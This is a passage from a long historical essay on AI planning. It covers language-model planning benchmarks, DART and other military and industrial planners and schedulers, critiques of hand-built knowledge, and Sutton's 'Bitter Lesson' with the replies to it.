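| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The small overall lead is the net result of large wins in some domains and large losses in others. The planners also complement each other. For instance, DecStar did better than Scorpion Maidu on sandwiches and spanners. Running all three planners on every task, using three ordinary processor cores, would have solved at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini solved.

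Random names lowered the other models' scores more, with GPT-5 falling from 205 to 152 tasks solved and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total. It can evidently plan with meaningless symbols, though it had to write much longer reasoning to do so.

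Debnath and colleagues found a larger effect in October 2026, with a different model and easier problems. As they renamed a growing share of the predicates in block problems, the share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent. The model never refused a task but made more and more mistakes in its actions. The effect of names depends on the model, and successive models differ so much that any figure will date quickly. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 20 of the 360 standard tasks.

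The language models need far more hardware. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. One way to reduce the computation is to have a language model write a planning program once and then reuse it. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write Python programs for particular domains, then combine and alter those that produced the shortest plans over several rounds. The best programs scored 0.91 for plan quality, compared with 0.93 for leading planners. Generating the programs cost an average of $1.82 per domain. The finished programs took about half a second per task, but each works in only one domain.

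None of these methods guarantees a shortest plan, and Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid one. It is easy to check that a plan works, but proving that no shorter one exists requires ruling out every alternative. Specialised planners remain far better at this.

### Why learning does not remove the hardness

Bylander's result applies to the problem itself, whatever method is used to solve it. He points out that it holds whether the operators are written down or hidden inside a function that returns the next state. Replacing the PDDL operators with a neural network that predicts the effects of actions therefore leaves the search just as hard, provided the network can represent the same problems.

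The same goes for a model that produces plans directly. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) notes that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of fluents, while the time a language model takes to read a text once grows only with the square of the text's length. A single pass therefore can't search such a space in general. Written reasoning gives the model more passes, but on the hardest problems the amount of reasoning would have to grow exponentially too. On some tasks with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments).

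Sometimes the plan itself is too long. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A short program can print them, but any system that chooses each move separately must make more than a million choices.

Like planners, learned systems do well on problems with a helpful structure and fail on some others. In block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table before building the stacks, the shortcut Bylander had described. Knowing such shortcuts is valuable because a general planner may not find them by itself.

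Shortcuts are less useful for some questions, such as whether a state is unreachable, which can only be proved by ruling out every path to it. The gains that Huang and colleagues saw from larger models and longer reasoning hardly extended to questions about reachability or landmarks, the facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. Keeping lists of visited states and dead ends in files didn't generally help either. They tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the strongest models may do better.

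### Whether search costs caused the decline

Knowledge-based systems declined in AI research between about 1995 and 2002, the same years in which planners sped up most, so slow search does not seem to explain why researchers moved away from symbolic methods. Expert systems had run into trouble earlier, although many of them did little searching. R1 fired about a thousand rules on a typical order, which was little work even for a 1980s computer.

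Opinions of planners may have lagged behind the technology. A researcher who gave up on planners in 1990 had no particular reason to look at them again in 2000. The improvements also mostly concerned problems in which the planner knows the initial state and every action has one outcome, and neither is true for a robot in a real building. Bonet and Geffner admitted that the best general planners still performed much worse than programs written for a single problem, so a company with one scheduling task might reasonably have preferred a dedicated program.

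These are good explanations for why planners did not spread further, but not for the move to learning. Researchers who wanted to save computing time are unlikely to have chosen deep learning, which needed far more.

Slow search probably did more harm indirectly, because people had to write more knowledge by hand to make up for it. Early BDI agents relied on hand-written plan libraries for this reason. Similarly, a haulier with a slow planner would have to pay someone to write advice such as "load every parcel for London before leaving Paris", and to revise it whenever the routes changed. HSP's estimate, which is computed automatically from the operators, supplies some of that advice.

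## Military and industrial planning systems that succeeded

When the United States moved its forces to the Gulf in the winter of 1990–91, military planners checked some of their transport plans with a program called DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. People wrote the plans, and DART helped them find mistakes and estimate whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. DART is probably the best-known success of AI planning, although it did not search for plans as STRIPS did.

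### The data DART worked on

An American operation plan comes with a database of every unit and load that has to move, called time-phased force and deployment data. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, list the fields. With invented values, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Transport company, 180 people, 900 tons of cargo |
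| Origin, and date ready to load | Home base, day 3 |
| Port of departure, and date available to load | Port A, day 5 |
| Means of transport | Ship |
| Port of arrival, with earliest and latest dates | Port B, days 20 to 24 |
| Destination, and required delivery date | Desert camp, day 27 |

In the parcel example's terms, the origin is part of the initial state and the destination is an explicit goal with a deadline. The ports, ship and dates in between are a plan someone has already chosen. A medium-sized database had about 7,000 such entries, and a large one had 40,000.

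DART's editor let a planner use menus to select a group of entries and change them all with one command. It translated these choices into a database query. It also had about thirty ready-made queries to find common errors, such as dates out of order, the same port for departure and arrival, more passengers than a unit's authorised strength, or cargo marked for air transport that could not go by air. Most of these checks came from error reports the military already used, so nobody had to interview specialists to discover the rules.

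### The feasibility check

To test a plan, a planner worked through these steps:

1. Choose a deployment database and describe the transport available, including the numbers and types of aircraft and ships, the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals are open.
2. Compare the total load with the total capacity, as a rough first check.
3. Run a simulation of the movements. DART offered two simulators, one of which, RAPIDSIM, the military was already using.
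4. Study the results on graphs, change the plan or the transport, and run the simulation again.

The rough check is arithmetic. Suppose 900 tons have to arrive by air within seven days, and ten aircraft each carry 30 tons and need three days for a round trip. They can deliver about 100 tons a day, or 700 by the deadline. If the airport can unload only 80 tons a day, the figure falls to 560. Planners need a simulation when thousands of loads with different dates must share the same aircraft and ports.

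If a plan was infeasible, people decided what to do. They could find more ships, use another port or let a unit arrive late, depending on what the commander wanted to do with that unit. DART had explicit goals and a hand-built world model, but people did most of the searching for a workable plan.

DART's designers also wanted it to generate plans by expanding a list of major forces into a full database, adding supporting units and their cargo. In December 1992, two years after DART first went into use, Berliner and colleagues reported that the program still lacked this function.

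### A prototype in weeks

In May 1990 Major Steve Cross proposed a crisis-planning programme to DARPA. DART began as a place to try out ideas from that programme, and little of it existed when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August. The US Transportation Command, which organises military transport, then identified several urgent needs, and the developers worked intensively that autumn to meet them. The command's outline of how it would use DART is dated 30 October. A functional specification followed on 10 November, and a test report and a users' manual on 16 November. The developers wrote the software at roughly the same time as the outline and the specification, so the dates don't show exactly how long the work took, but it was clearly weeks or a few months.

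The Transportation Command and the US European Command used DART in the winter of 1990–91. The developers held twelve review meetings between January and October 1991, and users reported faults and requested changes. After the Gulf War, several commands used DART for planning conferences, exercises, studies and crises.

The developers could work so fast because the deployment data, codes for places and types of unit, error rules and a simulator already existed. Berliner and colleagues write that other military systems already performed all of DART's major functions in some form. In their view, the main problem was that slow procurement had kept planners from getting modern workstations, relational databases and graphical displays. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from ordinary computing.

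Reports differ on how much time DART saved. Berliner and colleagues write that the time between running a simulation and making changes based on it, which had often been days, fell to minutes. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, report that feasibility estimates that had taken four days took hours with DART. Both could be right, since one round of changes is only part of an estimate. In the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the bigger claim that AI planning techniques generated in hours a plan that would have taken weeks with older methods. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that DART had no plan generator at the time. None of these figures comes from a timed comparison of two groups of planners working on the same problem.

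### Did DART repay 30 years of AI research?

Many accounts of DART add that it paid back everything DARPA had spent on AI research over the previous three decades. An early version of this claim is in the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (August 1994), which says DART "reportedly more than offset all the money" the agency had put into AI in 30 years. The assessment gives no calculation or source for the claim.

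The claim grew as others repeated it. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites the Commerce report but leaves out "reportedly", and has DART repaying all the US government's investment in AI, not just DARPA's. Russell and Norvig attribute the original version to DARPA itself. DARPA (2007) interviewed Victor Reis, who ran the agency when DART went into use. He discussed its Gulf War work at some length but did not mention DART. That is only weak evidence against the claim, since people leave things out of interviews.

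One can at least estimate how much DART would have had to save. Tables in the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) give federal spending on AI research by year. DARPA's part, including the Strategic Computing programme, was as follows:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research ($ million) | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 | 176.7 |
| Applied research ($ million) | 56 | 78 | 138 | 135.5 | 151 | 558.5 |

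DART would have had to save more than $735 million to cover these five years alone. The wider claim about all government spending would require savings of more than $1 billion for the same period. Earlier years add less because budgets were small. In the 1960s, AI received about a third of the $2.3 million a year that DARPA gave to a large computing project at MIT.

Savings in planners' time could not have come close to $735 million. Even if DART had done the work of 1,000 planners costing $100,000 a year each, saving that much would have taken more than seven years. Most of the money would have had to come from the transport itself, through fewer half-empty flights or fewer chartered ships. Calculating those savings would require knowing what the planners would have done with their old tools. A large enough saving is possible in an operation of that size, but without such a comparison the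 claim is better read as praise for DART than as a calculated figure.

### The programme around DART

The programme Cross proposed became the ARPA–Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative (ARPI). DARPA was called ARPA for part of the 1990s. Tate puts the programme's budget at $66 million from 1989 to 1998. According to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), university groups studied basic methods, industrial laboratories combined them, and the most promising combinations went into demonstrations for military staff. Another firm and BBN, a research company that also worked on DART, gave all the groups the same sample data, software and language for describing plans, so no group had to collect its own military knowledge.

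The first of the four main demonstrations in the period BBN covers was DART. The others were SOCAP, which generated plans; TARGET, which helped people in different places plan together; and a tool for planning air campaigns.

SOCAP was much closer to the planners of the earlier sections. It used SIPE-2, a planner from SRI International (formerly the Stanford Research Institute). SIPE-2 and O-Plan, from the University of Edinburgh, are hierarchical planners, which use templates to break a task into steps. A template for "deliver the parcel" might contain the steps load, drive and unload, and another might break "load" into smaller steps. This takes less search than starting from the operators alone, but people have to write the templates. Fikes and Garvey write that hierarchical planners became the usual choice for real-world planning, including at NASA, because they use human expertise that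 a program would otherwise have to rediscover.

Bienkowski (1996), in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*, describes a typical SOCAP problem, in which the goal was to protect a country's territory:

1. The user chooses a general strategy, such as a show of force or a full defence.
2. The program adds a goal for each enemy threat, and the plan assigns forces to deal with it.
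3. It adds the movements needed to get those forces into the country.
4. It adds stops on the way where they are needed, and works out how long each movement takes.
5. It adds further movements and their durations.

SOCAP then passed its list of major forces to a second program, which added supporting units, and DART checked whether the transport was feasible. If the user removed a threat or a resource, SOCAP could work out which parts of the plan had to change.

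SRI showed SOCAP at the US Central Command and the Pentagon in early 1992. Bienkowski writes that this demonstrated feasibility "but not the operational effectiveness" of the method. SOCAP's knowledge came from a teaching scenario at a staff college, whereas DART used the military's own deployment data. SIPE-2 could not reason about time until the team added that ability, and at first users could not choose which goal to work on next. Some critics argued that officers do not plan by breaking tasks into smaller tasks, and that the notation could not express principles such as economy of force. Bienkowski replied that they had overlooked SOCAP's most useful abilities, which were to explore alternatives, do tedious detailed planning and prepare input for simulators. Using SOCAP for these tasks would have made it more like DART.

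The air campaign tool, by contrast, guided people through writing a plan and pointed out missing parts. Fikes and Garvey report that officers used it in exercises in Korea and Europe and to plan flights enforcing the no-fly zones after the war. SOFTools, a later program for small special-operations missions, also left the main decisions to people. Studies found that it cut planning time to a quarter, and it remained in use for several years.

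### Scheduling aircraft

Scheduling programs did better than plan generators. Given a list of jobs, these programs assign each one a time and an aircraft or machine. ADANS, the Airlift Deployment Analysis System, scheduled flights for the US Air Force during the same Gulf deployment. Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed it for the command that ran military airlift. DART estimated whether a plan was feasible, while ADANS produced schedules for actual missions. The methods in ADANS came more from operations research than from AI.

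ARPI's most directly usable results were also schedulers, according to Fikes and Garvey. Their main example is the Barrel Allocator, which Carnegie Mellon University built and the Air Force's Air Mobility Command used to assign aircraft and crews. Missions usually outnumbered aircraft, so no schedule could satisfy every request. A human scheduler might know that one mission could leave a day late, information the program didn't have. The human could relax that mission's departure date, see how the program used the freed aircraft, and try something else if the result was poor.

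SRI and Carnegie Mellon later built a prototype, the Flight Manager's Assistant, to handle problems that arise once flights are under way. At Air Mobility Command, each flight manager looked after particular missions, and a sensible fix for one could harm another. For example, a delayed aircraft diverted to a different airport might take a parking space that another aircraft needed. The program monitored weather, airports and aircraft for problems, and accounted for the effects on other flights when it rescheduled missions.

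A simpler program planned how to load the aircraft. People moved pictures of trucks and helicopters around a picture of the hold, and the program used the shape and weight of each item to keep the aircraft balanced. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* reports that preparing and changing loads took about an hour with this program, down from about a week.

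### Factories, printers and simulated pilots

One of the first AI schedulers for industry was ISIS, which Mark Fox and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon developed in the early 1980s for a Westinghouse factory that made turbine blades. They found that the factory's schedulers spent only 10 to 20 per cent of their time scheduling and the rest asking colleagues about anything that might affect an order, such as a broken machine or a missing tool. ISIS therefore stored due dates, costs and machine limits as explicit constraints, and recorded which could be relaxed if they conflicted. The researchers tested it on a model of the factory, but the factory did not use it routinely. A program could search through combinations of constraints faster than a person, but people still had to gather current information about the factory, such as which machines were broken.

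Xerox had an easier problem because it also designed the machine the planner would control. In the 2000s Wheeler Ruml, Minh Do and colleagues wrote a planner for printers made of many modules, including one prototype with more than 170. For each sheet, the initial state is blank paper in a feeder and the goal is a finished page in the right place in the stack. The planner's operators describe what each module can do and how long it takes. Several times a second, the planner has to find a route that keeps a new sheet from colliding with those already moving through the machine. When a module fails, the planner finds new routes for the sheets still inside.

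The Xerox planner is probably the closest of these systems to the truck example, with explicit goals, written operators and automatic search. Like HSP, it computed its heuristic from the operators, and it needed no hand-written advice about which routes to prefer. It was hundreds of times faster than the general planners the team compared it with. It controlled several prototypes of commercial machines, which falls short of routine use by customers.

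Some BDI agents also reached regular use. In the 1990s Australian defence researchers used them to simulate pilots in SWARMM, a simulation for studying air combat. Each pilot had a library of tactics, which analysts could read and change between runs. Hand-written plans suited this work because the analysts wanted to know what would happen if pilots followed particular tactics, and because a missing exception could spoil a study but not endanger a real aircraft.

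Today, companies that need schedules often use constraint solvers. A person describes the jobs, machines and rules, and the solver repeatedly rules out times that cannot work. Suppose two trucks each need the same loading bay for an hour between eight and ten, and one has to leave by nine. The solver gives that truck the first hour, which leaves the second for the other truck. On larger problems, it also has to try possible times and backtrack when one fails. Google's free solver CP-SAT has won several medals in the MiniZinc Challenge, an annual solver competition. The competition measures performance on test problems, but a company's savings also depend on how accurately someone describes its jobs.

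The systems got to different stages:

| System | What it did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| DART | Edited and checked transport plans | Regular use by several commands |
| ADANS | Scheduled airlift flights | Regular use |
| Barrel Allocator | Assigned aircraft and crews | Regular use |
| Air campaign tool | Guided people in writing plans | Exercises and some operations |
| SOFTools | Helped plan small missions | Regular use for several years |
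| SWARMM | Simulated pilots | Regular use in defence studies |
| Xerox planner | Routed sheets through printers | Prototypes of commercial machines |
| SOCAP | Generated military plans | Demonstrations |
| Flight Manager's Assistant | Rescheduled flights | Prototype |
| ISIS | Scheduled a factory | Prototype |

### Failures in similar settings

In 1991 *AI Magazine* published Stephen Sloane's case study of an attempt to introduce expert systems and other new computing on a US Navy aircraft carrier. The technology was meant to improve the ship's combat readiness, but the crew rejected it. Sloane gave two reasons. First, the Navy had asked the crew, rather than its research organisations, to develop the system, and this work conflicted with the routine of running the ship. Second, the technology was unsuitable for the crew's tasks, or the experienced officers believed it was.

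Two of DARPA's own programmes were hard to fit into existing systems. The first, called JFACC after the commander who directs an air campaign, began in 1996. It aimed to cut the time needed to respond to a new mission from days to hours or minutes, and demonstrations suggested that this was possible. But Fikes and Garvey report that most of the results never reached the Air Force, because changing or replacing parts of its existing systems would have been costly and risky. The Air Force mainly received improved versions of the Barrel Allocator and the air campaign tool, which had both come out of ARPI. JAGUAR, which started in 2003, was supposed to continue the work with automatic plan generation. It did not go into operation either, again because it did not match the systems in use, but later programmes borrowed its way of representing plans.

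### Conditions for success

The systems in regular use shared several features. DART and the airlift schedulers could use terms their organisations had already agreed on, so nobody had to invent a predicate for a type of unit or a latest arrival date. Much of their data was in databases that other people maintained for other reasons. They dealt with countable resources such as aircraft, crews and ports. People could change the results. The same kind of problem also kept coming up, which gave users a reason to learn the program and developers a chance to fix it.

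These conditions would have reduced several of the problems discussed earlier. When terms are already agreed, the knowledge engineer avoids much of the hardest early work, and when somebody else updates the database, part of the maintenance is already done. People who review each plan can also catch some of what the model leaves out.

But meeting the five conditions is not enough for a planning system to succeed. Planning an air campaign is a daily job with standard terms, a limited number of aircraft and experienced staff to correct the plans, yet JFACC and JAGUAR mostly failed. Work on an aircraft carrier also involves many repeated tasks, standard terms and limited resources, so the conditions would have been little help in predicting failure there either.

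A better predictor may be whether an organisation can use a program without changing much else. DART ran on a single workstation if needed. It took its data from the military's main planning system, on magnetic tape if necessary, and could send the edited data back in the same format. If it had failed, planners could have returned to their old tools the next day. Using JFACC's results required changes to those tools. The PEIRS laboratory system also fits this pattern, since it ended when its hospital bought incompatible software.

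Involving users in development can go wrong, as it did on the carrier, where the crew had to help develop the system while doing their normal jobs. DART's developers also relied heavily on military planners, who set its requirements and reported its faults, but contractors wrote the code.

Not all of the conditions are necessary, either. Nobody reviews the Xerox planner's route for each sheet, and nobody could at several sheets a second. This is acceptable because the machine's sensors detect most failures and a bad plan usually wastes only some paper. Human review matters more when mistakes are serious or hard for a program to detect, as they are in a military deployment.

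### Survivorship bias

Looking for what successful systems have in common can mislead, because designers of failed projects have less reason to write about them and leave fewer reports. The people who described these successes also had a stake in them. Berliner and colleagues worked for organisations that helped build DART, and Fikes and Garvey wrote for a series of articles on DARPA's contribution to AI.

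A fairer test would start from a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes, as Gill did with commercial expert systems. The Strategic Computing programme is a small example. DARPA announced it in 1983, planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years, and chose three main applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a driverless land vehicle and a battle-management system for the Navy. According to the National Academies, contractors had trouble meeting the milestones of the major projects, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems. None of the three became as well known as DART, which had been a test project until the war created a sudden demand for it.

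Among the systems ARPI demonstrated, officers used DART and the air campaign tool in real operations, and both helped people write or check plans. SOCAP, which generated plans from goals, was only demonstrated in the period Bienkowski describes. This suggests that getting a program to choose actions officers would trust was harder than storing goals explicitly or building a model by hand. Two or three projects are too few to settle the matter, especially since DART also benefited from a war.

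### Trials with newer AI

Military planners are now trying out language models for some of the same work. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project to combine language models with simulations for planning staff at two commands, including the European Command, which used DART in 1991. The announcement did not include error rates.

In DASH-2, an experiment the same year, AI tools suggested responses to battle problems. The US Air Force published some of the results and said the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it. The software's error rate was about the same as people's. Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the work, cautioned that some of the options were not completely viable.

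Software that proposes more options than a human team can make more work for whoever checks them, even if its error rate is the same. If one option in five is bad, a team that proposes ten options has two bad ones to find, while software that proposes 300 has 60. A DART-style feasibility check could reject those that need more aircraft than are available, but an officer would still have to spot the ones that are feasible but unwise.

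## How learning replaced hand-built knowledge

Critics attacked hand-built knowledge long before learned systems could do better. Each expected explicit models to fail for a different reason, and learning later got around only some of the problems they identified.

### Dreyfus on skills that people cannot state

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s. He argued that human expertise depends mainly on skill and a sense of the situation, neither of which people store as rules. An experienced driver, for example, sizes up the traffic and reacts. According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because nobody can turn the skill into the explicit instructions a computer needs.

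Many AI researchers ridiculed Hubert Dreyfus, and Feigenbaum called his philosophy "cotton candy". Alan Turing had already given the best reply in 1950, when he pointed out that failing to find rules for a skill doesn't prove there are none. McCarthy added that a program might represent knowledge as explicit statements even if people don't.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so Dreyfus was wrong about computers. Engineers relied heavily on networks trained to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, rather than writing down everything a good driver knows. Dreyfus had assumed that a computer can use only what somebody has stated explicitly, which is not true of a system that learns. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) accepted that neural networks could capture some of the tendencies he considered essential to expertise.

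### McDermott on deduction

Drew McDermott, who had helped find the Yale shooting problem, had worked on logical methods himself. In his 1987 paper "A Critique of Pure Reason", he attacked the plan of first expressing people's knowledge in logic and later working out how programs would use it. That plan depends on most reasoning being deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. McDermott thought very few interesting inferences were deductive.

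Suppose a truck is late. A dispatcher who knows that traffic jams delay trucks can't deduce that this one was stuck in a jam, because a breakdown would explain the delay equally well. The dispatcher has to judge which cause is more likely, and a list of true statements about jams and breakdowns contains no method for doing so.

McCarthy answered the draft in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that finding a cause takes more than deduction, but thought deduction was still essential. He also rejected McDermott's remark that people don't prove their plans will work. McCarthy replied that people do something very similar within a model, and use other kinds of reasoning to decide whether the model fits the world. The plan for delivering a horse as a parcel shows why this distinction matters, because it was valid within a model that was wrong.

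*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a draft reply in McCarthy's files, proposes asking which inferences a program could usefully make by deduction, whether or not people reason that way. For example, someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but a program can also use geometry to prove it. The draft warns that such advances take many years and expects that advances in common sense will too. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives no date by which the work should have succeeded.

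In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) agreed with McDermott about deduction but still wanted researchers to write knowledge down before programming. He argued that a program has to choose which inferences are worth making, so researchers should formalise its preferences and plans as well as its beliefs. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) thought McDermott had understated the problems with logic.

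One of those problems is inconsistency. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, points out that in classical logic anything follows from a set of beliefs that contains a contradiction. If a trucking company's records placed truck 7 in both Paris and Lyon, and included the rule that no truck can be in two places at once, the company could prove from them that every parcel had arrived. People hold conflicting beliefs without drawing such conclusions. Birnbaum still credits the logicists with showing that a program can use explicit statements for purposes its designer never foresaw.

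McDermott's critique is much stronger against general common-sense reasoning than against planners, because planners need other kinds of reasoning mainly to diagnose why a step failed.

### Acting without a world model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to building a detailed world model at all. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he recalls that the few mobile robots of the time were designed as if nothing around them would move. They sensed their surroundings, computed for 15 minutes on a mainframe, moved a couple of feet and started again. Anyone who walked past in the meantime made the model out of date. Brooks's first robot used a small on-board processor to link its sensors to its motors through simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles. It steered round people on its first day. His premise was that a robot doesn't need to keep an internal model up to date when it can look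 again.

But a robot can only look at what is within range. To collect a parcel from a depot across town, it needs some record of where the depot is. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in 1991 that creatures without concepts can do a surprising amount, but only up to a point. Faster computers also weakened the complaint about delays, since planners such as Xerox's could later keep up with a moving machine.

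Phil Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, made a related case in 1987 with Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. They held that in everyday activity people rarely work through a detailed plan and mostly respond to the situation as it develops. Pengi referred to things by their role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", instead of naming and tracking every block. A delivery program could similarly have one rule for "the parcel I am carrying", whereas most planners generate a separate action for each parcel.

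Dreyfus liked representing things by their function, but in 2007 he objected that Agre and Chapman's program Pengi had no skill and did not learn. He also objected that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. In both cases, people had decided in advance what the program should notice. Brooks, Agre and Chapman had removed most of the world model, but an engineer still had to supply the knowledge in another form.

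### Where learned systems get their knowledge

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. A simple version keeps an estimate V for each choice and updates it after every attempt:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each result moves the estimate. Suppose the reward is minus the number of hours a delivery takes. The program rates the coast road at −2 and the motorway at −2.8, so it takes the coast road. Then roadworks lengthen the trip to four hours. With α at 0.25, the estimate for the coast road drops to −2.5 after one such trip and to about −2.9 after two, and the program switches to the motorway.

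Nobody had to enter the roadworks into the program. But it also has no fact about them that a dispatcher could delete when the work ends, so it will detect the change only if it sometimes tries the coast road again.

DeepMind's program MuZero, introduced in 2019, also learned the model it used to look ahead. It learned to play chess, Go, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari video games without a built-in model of how moves change the game. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another uses that list and a possible move to predict the reward and the next list. A third estimates how good the position is and which moves are worth trying. MuZero then searches through these lists much as a planner searches through states.

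Training makes the predicted rewards, results and moves more accurate, but it doesn't require the lists to record where a particular piece stands. MuZero's model therefore has no named facts like at(parcel, London), which also limits how people can give it a goal.

Language models get most of their knowledge from text by learning to predict the next word or word fragment. People who write about deliveries know that a parcel stays behind after someone unloads it, so a model that predicts their sentences well has to pick up a good deal of this kind of knowledge, which Cyc's staff had entered by hand.

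Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, doubts that this amounts to a world model. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. That claim is too strong, since even the medium-sized model that Huang and colleagues tested could usually predict the result of an action. Sutton's other complaint is better founded. An ordinary language model can take an unexpected event into account within the conversation, but its underlying network doesn't change.

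### What replaced the engineer's hours

Learned systems still need a lot of human work, although it takes a different form:

| Building a system by hand | Nearest equivalent in learning |
|---|---|
| Interviewing specialists | Collecting text, images and records, and labelling some of them |
| Writing rules and operators | Using computing power to adjust a network |
| Writing a model for a planner to search | Building environments in which a program can practise |
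| Reviewing wrong answers with a specialist | Asking people to mark or compare answers |

Specialists have returned in some of these roles. Labelbox, which sponsored Patel's interview, advertises realistic training environments and a large network of subject-matter experts. In a common form of human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then favours answers with high predicted scores. A specialist only has to recognise a good answer, which is usually easier than stating a rule. Ripple-down rules had a similar advantage.

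The economics also changed because one trained model can serve many fields. PUFF's rules were useful only for lung tests. A language model costs far more to train than PUFF cost to build, but it can answer questions about lungs, chemistry and deliveries, so companies can spread the cost over far more users than any expert system had.

The switch to learned systems meant giving up a model and a goal that people could read and edit. A road is harder to find and delete in a trained network than in the truck domain. Tom Gruber's website calls such models largely black boxes and suggests that people should teach programs by explaining their decisions as well as demonstrating them. A hidden mistake can be serious. For example, researchers found that surgical pen marks beside harmless moles easily misled a commercial system for detecting skin cancer.

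Hand-built systems were also often harder to read than their designers promised. A commenter on Software Memories' *AI memories* who helped move XCON into DEC recalls that new rules repeatedly sent the program into endless loops. Its developers added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order and wrote some of the hardest parts as ordinary program code. Someone reading a single rule would therefore have missed much of what determined the result.

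### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton made the best-known general argument for learning in a short essay. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, begins with the premise that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed have little choice but to add human knowledge, yet within a few years they will have far more power. He then makes four historical observations:

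1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for finding and storing knowledge, and leave out their own ideas about things like space and objects. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

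The argument supports search as much as learning, so it doesn't count against planners as such. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and had the rules of chess built in. Those rules are a perfect hand-written world model. In chess, search worked better than built-in advice about good play, the kind of advice that Ghallab and colleagues left out of PDDL. The planner HSP also fits the lesson, because it computed its own estimates from the operators.

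MuZero, which appeared eight months after the essay, is a better test because it learned the model as well. In board games it roughly matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had been given the rules, so learning the model made hand-written rules unnecessary but did little to improve play. It helped more in Atari games, where nobody had a convenient set of rules for what appears on the screen.

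### Brooks and Kambhampati reply

Brooks answered within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that learning moves human effort into datasets, labels and network design, and that a fair comparison has to count everything each approach requires. His main example is the convolutional network, whose designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. It can apply one filter with 9 weights at all 10,000 positions in a small image. With separate weights for each position, it would need 90,000 weights and would have to learn the same pattern again in every place.

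Sutton had named convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. But he also told researchers not to build in symmetries, and convolution is based on one. Later work partly supported him. In 2020 Google researchers tested a design with much less of this structure built in, and it matched the best convolutional networks when trained on enough images but did worse with fewer. Built-in knowledge can therefore substitute for data, which helps a haulier with a few hundred records more than a company with billions of pictures.

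Brooks also warned that progress in chips was slowing and that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. He was right about the cost, but companies have kept increasing the computation despite the slowdown by buying more chips.

The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati made a different objection in 2021. He agreed that learning was the right approach to tasks such as recognising faces, where people can't explain what they know. But he thought it wasteful for a system to learn from examples what people can already state. For instance, researchers had trained a system on billions of examples of Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple rules. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and tries to work them out by watching colleagues. He had also heard of companies turning their written procedures into data so that a network could learn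 the procedures from it.

His distinction helps show where hand-written models have lasted. A haulier can easily state the conditions for loading a parcel, and a planner can use them immediately. Language models have weakened his complaint that learned systems can't take advice, because anyone can now give them procedures in plain English. But language models don't always follow those procedures, while a planner never loads a parcel in the wrong city if the written conditions forbid it.

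### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton has doubts about large language models, though many people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger ones. He told Patel that these models exploit massive computation and also build in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he contrasts learning from static text with the way an infant learns by examining toys.

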